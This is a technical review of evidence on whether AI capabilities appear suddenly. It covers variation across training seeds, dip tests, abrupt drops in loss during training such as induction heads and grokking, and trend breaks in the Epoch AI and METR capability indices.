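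Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size, each from a different random seed. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to use) per layer. Each model attempted 64,000 sums, scored by exact match. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, with models in one getting few or no sums right and models in the other getting many right. With 64,000 sums, the standard error of a score is at most 0.2 percentage points, so chance in the choice of test sums can't explain the gap.

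### How a gradual change looks like a jump

Suppose every failed run scores 0% and every successful run scores 80%, and the share of successful runs rises steadily with model size.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Largest | 80% | 64% | 80% |

The average score is 80% times the share of runs that succeed, so it rises by 16 points with each increase in size. The most common score jumps from 0% to 80% once most runs succeed. A researcher who trained one model at each size would see a single clean jump 54% of the time, at any of the three increases in size. In another 39% of cases, the score would fall at least once as models grew. In the rest, all four models would get the same score.

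The addition results followed this pattern. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20%. Both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually over the range of model sizes where the most common score jumped. Using the same seed at every size doesn't remove the role of chance, because the same seed produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes.

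It takes many runs to see the gradual change in the share that succeed. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error of the measured share is 3.5 percentage points with 200 runs but 22 with five.

The mixture of successful and failed runs can also explain why some scores get worse as models grow. In a second task, models had to count from one number to another. As Zhao and colleagues made the models wider, average accuracy fell and then rose. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout, and the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

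### The worst token in each answer

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, just as it can create a jump in scores as model size increases. Suppose four runs have losses per token of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The runs would score about 96%, 67%, 2% and 0% on 40-token answers if token errors were independent.

Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition models with a continuous metric. For each answer, they gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step and took the loss on the token it predicted worst. They then averaged these losses over all answers. Averaging the loss over all tokens would have hidden most failures. A model with a loss of 0.01 on 39 tokens and 4 on the fortieth has an average loss of only 0.11, but less than a 2% chance of getting the whole sum right.

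The continuous metric has no threshold, but the runs still formed two clusters at the same sizes as under exact match, so exact match alone is unlikely to explain the split. The evidence for addition is visual, however, because Zhao and colleagues report no significance test for it. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out under the continuous metric and formed a less distinct cluster.

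### The smallest model that can succeed

Every run failed at the smallest sizes. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when each layer had eight heads, and at two heads per layer when the model had six layers. They formed a cluster separate from the failures as soon as they appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity that the task requires. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate how large a model needs to be.

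This is the best evidence in the experiment for a real threshold in size, but layers come in whole numbers, and going from two to three increases depth by 50%, so nobody can observe the sizes in between. Having no successes in 200 runs is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, so success below the threshold may be rare rather than impossible.

### Two clusters on MMLU

To reduce the compute needed for experiments with language models, Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with 0.5 billion parameters, and reset the weights in its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

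When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher.

A model that always answers with one of the four letters gets about 25% without knowing anything. A model near 0% is not producing the letters. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that did not, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The distance between the clusters also depends on the test, because with five options guessing would score about 20%.

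The runs also formed two clusters under a continuous loss, but learning the answer format alone could produce them. As on the BIG-bench multiple-choice tasks, the loss falls when a model becomes more likely to answer with any of the letters.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) gives separate evidence that the format matters. MMLU scores varied more between seeds in the standard format, where the model chooses a letter, than in a format based on the text of the answers.

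Another limitation is that the runs replaced only the last layers and shared the rest of the pretrained network. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a model relearns a skill, which may differ from how reliably it learns one from scratch. The comparison between model sizes is also limited, because Zhao and colleagues gave the larger model five passes through the data and the smaller one only two. Size may therefore not be the only reason the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher with 10% MMLU data.

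### Two rules of grammar

In a third experiment, the low-scoring runs had learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". Every question in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one, and the test used only sentences for which the two rules give different questions. The training data also contained statements to copy, whose structure could favour one rule or the other.

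When 90% of those statements favoured the correct rule, the three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The loss was also bimodal.

By design, one rule scores 0% on the test and the other scores 100%, so the test again determines the size of the gap. But the scoring doesn't force a model to follow one rule on every sentence. This makes the grammar task a better example than MMLU of something discrete in the models, although the models and their language were very simple.

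### Hartigan's dip test

Zhao and colleagues checked the MMLU and grammar clusters with the four-step test that Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985).

1. Sort the runs by score and plot, for each score, the share of runs at or below it. This gives a curve that climbs from 0 to 1.
2. Find the single-peaked distribution whose curve comes closest to the data. A curve of this kind gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
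3. Measure the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This gap is the dip.
4. Draw many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely, and calculate the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these samples with a dip at least as large as the real one.

Suppose 80 runs split evenly into two tight clusters. The cumulative curve of their scores rises steeply to 0.5, stays flat across the gap and then rises steeply to 1. A single-peaked distribution can't have a curve that is steep, flat and steep again, so even the closest one differs from it by about 0.25 at some point. This largest difference is the dip. Only about 5% of uniform samples of 80 have a dip above 0.05. For two tight clusters, the dip is roughly half the share of runs in the smaller one, so if only 8 of the 80 runs had failed, the dip would have been about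 0.05 and the result borderline.

The test uses the uniform distribution as its null model because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution most likely to produce a large dip, which makes the test cautious. For the loss in the 10% MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, so even uniform data would produce a dip that large in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

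That figure is not the probability that the runs form a single cluster. The test also doesn't show how many clusters there are or why they exist, and it can't establish a fixed unit, which would take at least three clusters.

A high p-value is poor evidence against clusters when there are few runs. *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the manual for a standard software package, gives an example with 50 points from each of two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. The combined distribution has two peaks, with a valley about 64% as high as the peaks, yet the test usually gives no significant result. With three runs or fewer, the dip statistic always has the same value, so no test is possible. With ten runs, a single failed run can't raise it above its minimum.

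The test has the opposite problem with very large samples. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) warn in *Z-Dip* that it picks up tiny irregularities and so rejects the hypothesis of a single peak even for distributions that effectively have one.

The spacing of scores on a short benchmark can cause a false positive much sooner. Suppose an evaluator scores 100 runs of a model that gets half of 30 items right on average. About 14% of runs will have the most common score, and nearly as many will have the one next to it. This clustering produces a dip of about 0.07, while the 5% threshold for 100 runs is about 0.047. The test would report more than one peak even though the runs form a single group. Kendall's remedy of "unrounding" the data before testing also works here.

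### Fitting two bell curves

An alternative is to fit the scores with one bell curve and then with two, and check whether using two improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) applied both methods to the scores of a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites. They were training it to click a search filter that it wrongly treated as already on. About 40% of the ten runs clustered around a success rate of 9%, and the rest around 80%.

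The dip test gave a p-value of 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten. Sahu and Pandey treat the second result as rejecting a single peak, though it is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Two bell curves fit the runs clearly better than one, by 13 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

However, this method assumes that each cluster is bell-shaped. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a paper on animal ornaments, points out that two bell curves will generally fit better than one even when the data form a single lopsided group. Success rates near 0% or 100% are often lopsided because they can't go past those limits. The evidence for two clusters in the agent's results is therefore suggestive but not strong.

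The agent still shows how one run can mislead. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey concluded from 0 successes in 14 attempts that no such training could teach the agent this click. When they repeated the training five times, the success rates were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%, and they withdrew the claim.

They also found that the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation. On this task, 48% came from which batch of training examples they had collected. The difference between a failed and a successful run may thus have an identifiable cause in the data, even if it looks like luck from the scores alone.

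### Replications and contrary results

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed part of the mixture account on ordinary language models. The study examined Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete a repeated string, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million. The growing share of successes fits what Zhao and colleagues found, but it is not separate evidence of two clusters. Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as successful if the right token was its most probable one, and that rule sorts any set of runs into two groups.

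They also found that runs with different seeds learned the same task at different times, and that larger models learned it earlier on average. Some failed runs might therefore have succeeded with more training, in which case the share of successes at a given size depends partly on when training stops. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), only some of the runs with five different seeds solved addition problems longer than those in training. Accuracy on the longer problems fluctuated a lot during training, so a run's group could also depend on when it was tested.

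van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Pythia models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each. Benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outliers, both of which had sudden spikes in their loss during training.

The two results are compatible because a benchmark averages over many items. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and each seed independently has a 60% chance of learning each one. Every item would divide the seeds into two groups, yet nearly all the seeds would score within 3 points of 60%. Consistent with this, van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between the answers of different seeds. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing on questions that none of the models could answer.

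Other recent studies used too few runs to establish whether runs split into two groups. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a particular mechanism formed at about the same point in training across three seeds. If 20% of runs were very different, a sample of three would include none of them about half the time. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports two groups among runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a stronger one, but it used only three to six seeds per condition.

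Large variation between seeds doesn't always mean the runs form two clusters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order was fixed. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight language models reached a perplexity (a measure derived from the loss, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These failures are too scattered to form a second cluster and look more like the long tail of a single group.

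Full training runs of larger models are even rarer. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters each, which another team trained from different seeds and has not released. Ten runs would probably reveal an even split, but if each run had a 10% chance of failing, there would be a 35% chance of seeing no failures.

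## Sudden changes within a single training run

A finished network's score doesn't show how the network learned, so researchers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and compare them. In some runs the loss hardly changes for a long time and then drops sharply. But when researchers have looked inside small networks, they have often found gradual change leading up to the drop.

### Induction heads

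The best-known sudden change during language model training involves a mechanism for continuing repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a passage and the latest word is "Mrs", the mechanism makes "Dursley" more probable. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

1. At every position, the first head copies in information about the token before it. The position of "Dursley" then holds a record that "Mrs" came just before.
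2. At the latest "Mrs", the second head finds positions with a matching record, in this case the position of "Dursley".
3. The second head raises the probability of the token at that position.

The second head is called an induction head. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by checking for steps 2 and 3 on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't have memorised.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through one training run each. The largest had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In models with at least two layers, four things changed early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

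- Induction heads formed.
- The average loss fell faster for a while, leaving a small bump in the curve.
- The losses on 10,000 individual tokens began to change in a different pattern.
- Models began to benefit more from earlier text. The loss on the 500th token of a passage had been less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th, and the gap grew to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.

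The last three measures are all calculated from the model's losses on ordinary text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The test for induction heads is more independent because it uses attention patterns on random tokens.

One-layer models normally show none of these changes, but they improved when Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer could perform the function of both heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit from earlier text. For the largest models, the evidence is mainly that the changes happened at the same time.

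### Gradual parts of a sudden drop

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the same mechanism in a two-layer network. The network saw two handwritten characters, each with one of five possible labels, then had to label a third character that matched one of the first two. It first learned to choose between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy and a loss of 0.69. The loss stayed there for a while and then dropped to almost zero.

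Singh and colleagues held selected internal signals constant throughout training and watched the rest of the network develop, to find out what had delayed the drop. They identified three parts of the mechanism, each of which developed smoothly, and suggest that their interaction causes the sudden drop.

No single head was essential either. The finished network got about 98% of answers right whether it used only its strongest induction head or only the others. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with just one second-layer head at a time, every head eventually learned the task, but the drop came at a different point for each.

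Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed an even simpler version. They proved that training changes the network in at most 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the formation of the induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length made it take about four times as long.

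### Hidden progress on parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* how steady change can produce a sudden drop in loss. They trained small networks on a single parity problem, whereas the quanta experiments mixed hundreds. In one version, the answer depended on three of the 50 positions. The loss stayed flat for most of training and then fell quickly.

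Barak and colleagues found evidence that training does not simply search at random until it hits on the right positions. If it did, some runs should succeed almost at once, because a random guess is as likely to be right on the first attempt as on any later one. None of their million runs succeeded that early. They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on random labels.

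They analysed a simplified network mathematically. Write each bit as +1 or −1, and divide the bits into three equal groups with one relevant bit in each. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone and raises each relevant weight at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The three relevant weights therefore stay equal, and their common value w follows

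dw/dt = w², so w = 1 / (1 − t)

Here t is training time, scaled so that w becomes infinite at t = 1. The table shows the result when each group has 10,000 bits, so the relevant bit has to outweigh 9,999 others.

| Training time | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 50.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 65.9% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 93.5% |

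The same equation applies throughout training, yet the network's error rate is at least 49% for about 97% of that time. This share would be about 70% with 100 bits in each group, and Barak and colleagues proved that it approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

The relevant weight also grows faster towards the end, so its growth is gradual only compared with the change in accuracy. Its reciprocal, 1/w, falls in a straight line, and anyone plotting that could use the first half of training to predict the drop. Whether an internal quantity looks gradual therefore depends partly on how the researcher expresses it.

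Whether the error plateaus on the parity task also depends on the network's design. In two of the designs that Barak and colleagues tried, the error fell steadily from the start.

### Delayed generalisation in modular addition

Sometimes a network learns its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later, when its performance on them suddenly improves. Researchers first saw this, which they call grokking, in Transformers. Some suspected that the architecture was responsible, but *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that others soon found it in different kinds of network.

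In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained one such case. They trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with all five random seeds.

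The finished network adds numbers much as a clock does. Moving the hour hand forward 9 hours and then another 5 leaves it at 2. The network represents each number as a rotation, combines the rotations for a and b, and scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called the key frequencies. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. For wrong answers, the five cosines partly cancel.

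Nanda and colleagues then measured the loss at earlier checkpoints in two ways. For the "restricted loss", they removed everything except the key frequencies to measure how well the general method works by itself. For the "excluded loss", they removed the key frequencies to measure how well the network does without that method. Both losses changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped.

They divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the general method while still relying on memory. In the last phase, weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, removes the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumps in this phase, after the general method has formed.

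This result shows that a sharp drop can come from gradual change inside the network even when the metric is continuous. The ordinary loss on new pairs has no threshold, but it also stayed high for a long time and then fell sharply.

However, Nanda and colleagues could define their two measures only after studying the finished network, because they needed to know its key frequencies. A researcher who tries enough internal quantities will probably find one that changes smoothly, just as Thom could find a unit to fit his circles. The evidence here is stronger, because removing the key frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. But these are small networks trained on artificial tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to the training of large language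 models.

### Breakthroughs hidden by the average

More recent work looks for sudden changes where the loss curve shows none. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide up the loss in two ways: by example, and by the direction in which training moves the network's parameters. For a short stretch of training, the change in an example's loss due to movement in one direction is approximately

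slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

Suppose the parameters move 0.1 in each of two directions, and one example's loss has slopes of −2.0 and +1.5 in those directions. The movements contribute −0.20 and +0.15 to the change in loss, so the loss falls by only 0.05, which hides the two larger changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, sum the contributions over time, and group examples whose curves look alike.

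They tested the method on a Transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by position, such as tens or hundreds, but did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1. Those digits made up at most 51% of any group, compared with 97% of the best group found with the new method.

The evidence for hidden breakthroughs is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate a breakthrough at the point where a curve bends most sharply, and call it hidden if it comes after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. By this definition, 35.5% of the groups had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But even a very gentle curve has a point where it bends most sharply, so the 35.5% is evidence about when the changes came, not how sudden they were.

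The result also depends on the choice of directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at checkpoints throughout training. When they used random directions instead, only 3.1% of the groups had hidden breakthroughs, although carries still made up 90% of the best group. The method's ability to find the carrying skill therefore depends less on this choice than its count of breakthroughs does.

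In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the study found groups of tokens with recognisable grammatical roles, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some pairs of groups, the loss fell for one while it rose for the other. Its plots show fairly sudden changes in loss along individual directions even where the total loss on the same tokens is smooth.

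Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough points to a discrete concept that the model has either learned or not. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the loss can drop abruptly while the weights follow one smooth equation, as the parity calculation shows.

### Several measures from one text

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, look for sudden changes in several measures. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds and 600 passes through the text. At each checkpoint they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

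They report that several measures changed abruptly around epochs 230 to 250, while the loss remained smooth. The average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell. They also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and calculated

D = variance of the counts / mean of the counts

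For a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events, D is 1. D for correct words began near 1 and ended well below it, while D for incorrect words did the opposite. Hong and Hong interpret this as a reorganisation of the model's language. A second measure, the difference between the whole distribution of counts and a Poisson distribution, changed at about the same time.

They treat these measures as independent, but all of them come from the same generated text and the same division into correct and incorrect words. The values of D are even more closely connected. Each window contains exactly 21 words, so every additional correct word means one fewer incorrect word. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p). This gives

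D for correct words = 1 − p

D for incorrect words = p

As p rises from 5% to 95%, D falls from 0.95 to 0.05 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.95 for incorrect ones. The reported swap would therefore occur in any model that gradually learned to spell, even without reorganisation. In this calculation, the distance from a Poisson distribution also depends on p, since it is close to zero for whichever kind of word is rare.

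During the transition, D for correct words moved back towards 1 while their distance from a Poisson distribution peaked, although the calculation implies that these should move in opposite directions. This may be because correct words were unevenly spread between windows at that point, which would be worth investigating.

The scoring also involves thresholds. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, and from Hong and Hong's description, the model seems to have always output its most probable character. A small change in probability could then turn "yo" into "you" throughout the text.

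Hong and Hong strengthen their study by averaging their measures over five seeds. If the runs had changed at very different times, the average would have changed more gradually, so the timing seems repeatable for this model and text. But the measures do not all change in the same narrow window, since growth in the number of different correct words speeds up between about epochs 250 and 400. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they did not examine the inside of the network, so we can't tell from their results whether anything there changed suddenly.

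### Time axes and checkpoints

How sudden a change looks also depends on the plot's horizontal axis. The table shows how much of that axis a change occurring between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens would occupy.

| Horizontal axis | Share of the axis |
|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 10 billion tokens | 25% |
| Linear, 0 to 137 billion tokens | 2% |
| Logarithmic, 34 million to 137 billion tokens | 8% |

Olsson and colleagues trained their small models for about 10 billion tokens and several of their larger ones for roughly 137 billion. A change that took the same number of tokens in both would therefore look gradual in a plot of the shorter runs and nearly vertical in a plot of the longer ones.

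A logarithmic axis stretches early training and compresses late training, which can make late changes look sharper. For example, if a network's accuracy rises between epochs 8,000 and 12,000 of a 40,000-epoch run, the rise takes up 10% of a linear axis but only about 4% of a logarithmic axis that starts at epoch 1. Hong and Hong used a linear axis to rule out logarithmic plotting as the cause of their transition. This was the more cautious choice, because their change, at epochs 230 to 250, would look even sharper on a logarithmic axis.

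Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look like a jump. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models about every 50 million tokens, which gives nearly 50 checkpoints between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They saved the larger models only when the number of training steps had doubled. For most of these models, that meant checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, only one of which falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. The plots for the larger models therefore can't show whether a change was abrupt or took a billion tokens.

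Wide spacing between checkpoints also makes coincidences more likely. Fifteen checkpoints have 14 intervals between them. If two unrelated changes were equally likely to fall in any interval, they would fall in the same one about 7% of the time. With 200 checkpoints, the chance would be about 0.5%. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that wide spacing makes the timing weaker evidence for their larger models.

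Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the same difficulty if they apply their method to larger models, where saving and analysing frequent checkpoints may take too many resources. In any such study, it helps to report when a change began and ended and how many checkpoints came in between, since neither depends on how the plot is drawn.

### Which level changes suddenly

Individual weights change in small increments during training. In the modular addition experiment, for example, a single training step typically moved each weight by about 0.001 or less. Anyone who claims that a network learns something suddenly therefore has to specify whether the sudden change is in a mechanism inside the network, the loss on certain examples or a benchmark score.

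A network's performance and its internal workings can change at different rates or times. In modular addition, the loss on new pairs fell suddenly while the general method formed gradually. Internal changes can also be fairly abrupt and precede better scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes language models in which attention patterns that follow grammar formed during a sharp drop in the loss, before scores on a grammar benchmark improved.

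The distinction also matters for the quanta hypothesis, which says that a network has either learned a skill or not. In the parity calculation, a network at time 0.90 scores no better than an untrained one, but it needs only a tenth as much further training to master the task. Calling the skill unlearned in both networks describes their scores well enough but leaves out a large difference in their weights.

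In principle, researchers could use such differences to predict a jump before it appears in the scores. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence so far for these early signs comes from researchers who already knew when the jump had happened.

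## Reasoning models and the capability indices, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can't follow a commercial model through training, so claims that AI progress sped up in 2024 rely on comparing released models. Most such claims use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon. Both seem to show progress speeding up around the time reasoning models arrived.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

A single benchmark can track progress only for a few years, because early models all score near 0% and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI joins many benchmarks by treating each as one item on the logistic item curve:

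expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together from every available score.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 120 and 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 110 scores 27% on the easier one and 2% on the harder one. A model at 160 scores 98% and 73%. Neither benchmark measures both models well, but a model at 135 scores 82% and 18%, which shows how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty.

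Slopes differ a lot in practice. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point gain in the index raises one score by 20 percentage points and the other by 47, so a jump on ARC-AGI could reflect an ordinary gain in the index.

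Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% interval for every other model relative to those two. It includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Where few benchmarks cover a range of ability, the assumed curve largely determines the distances within that range, much as it does on a test whose difficulty tiers are far apart.

### Measuring ability by task length

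METR uses human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

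P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. If h is two hours and α is 1, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes or less.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. It is a poor guide to how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The smooth curve also hides much all-or-nothing behaviour. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

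Few of the longest tasks have measured human completion times. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The enlarged collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of those under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third allowed one break at whatever date fitted best. The remaining five bent upwards at different rates, with the fastest reaching infinity at a finite date.

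Curves with more parameters nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later releases. It fitted each curve to the earliest releases, measured its error on releases over the next six months, then added one more release and repeated. It then removed data points, singly or in small blocks, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models fit best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

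The exception has at least two possible explanations. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models intensively by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). Epoch AI therefore doubts that the acceleration extends to all kinds of work. Alternatively, the test might have missed a real break, because WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

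Epoch AI also acknowledges that several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The term "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The study can date an acceleration to that period, but it does not show which change caused it.

### Why a break is hard to date

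The textbook test for a break compares the squared errors of one line with those of two. If S₁ is the total for one line, S₂ the total for two, and n the number of releases, the test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The 4 is the number of parameters in two lines. With eight releases, the single line's squared error must be at least about 4.5 times that of the two lines to reach the 5% significance level. METR's January trend rested on 11 record-setting models, for which the factor is about 2.4. With 24 releases, the factor would be only 1.35. These thresholds assume independent errors and a break date chosen in advance. An analyst who searches for the best date needs a stricter threshold, as Kendall did when searching for the best unit. Epoch AI's split avoids the search for a date because its date comes from a known change in the technology.

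Even when a single straight line clearly fails to fit an index, progress may have sped up gradually. Suppose an index follows 4t + 1.5t² for four years, so its growth rises steadily from 4 points a year to 16. Two straight lines with slopes of 7 and 13 can stay within 0.75 points of that curve. Errors of two or three points in the scores would hide the difference, and a reader shown only the lines would conclude that the rate of progress had suddenly nearly doubled. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of its method for detecting accelerations, which assumes a single break although real accelerations may be more continuous.

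The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's new collection of tasks left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, but cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for the same models also changed, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two collections measure slightly different trends.

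### A jump that unreleased models fill in

A later case shows how much the trend depends on which models are plotted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data, including data on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

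The unreleased models continue the faster rise in scores, which rules out the explanation that scores jumped once with the large Mythos models and otherwise rose at the old rate. The public models alone would fit that explanation, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The data could also reflect both a jump and faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. In METR's plot, the new rate is about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate, which implies an old rate of about 15. After a year, growth at 1.9 times the old rate gives the same total as growth at 1.63 times plus a jump of about 4 points. The two accounts differ by at most those 4 points, just after the break, so they are hard to tell apart with only a handful of models.

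METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders can't examine these questions properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Equal gaps on an assumed curve

These slope comparisons all treat the index, or the logarithm of the horizon, as an interval scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, and that we therefore can't say whether capability in general is accelerating.

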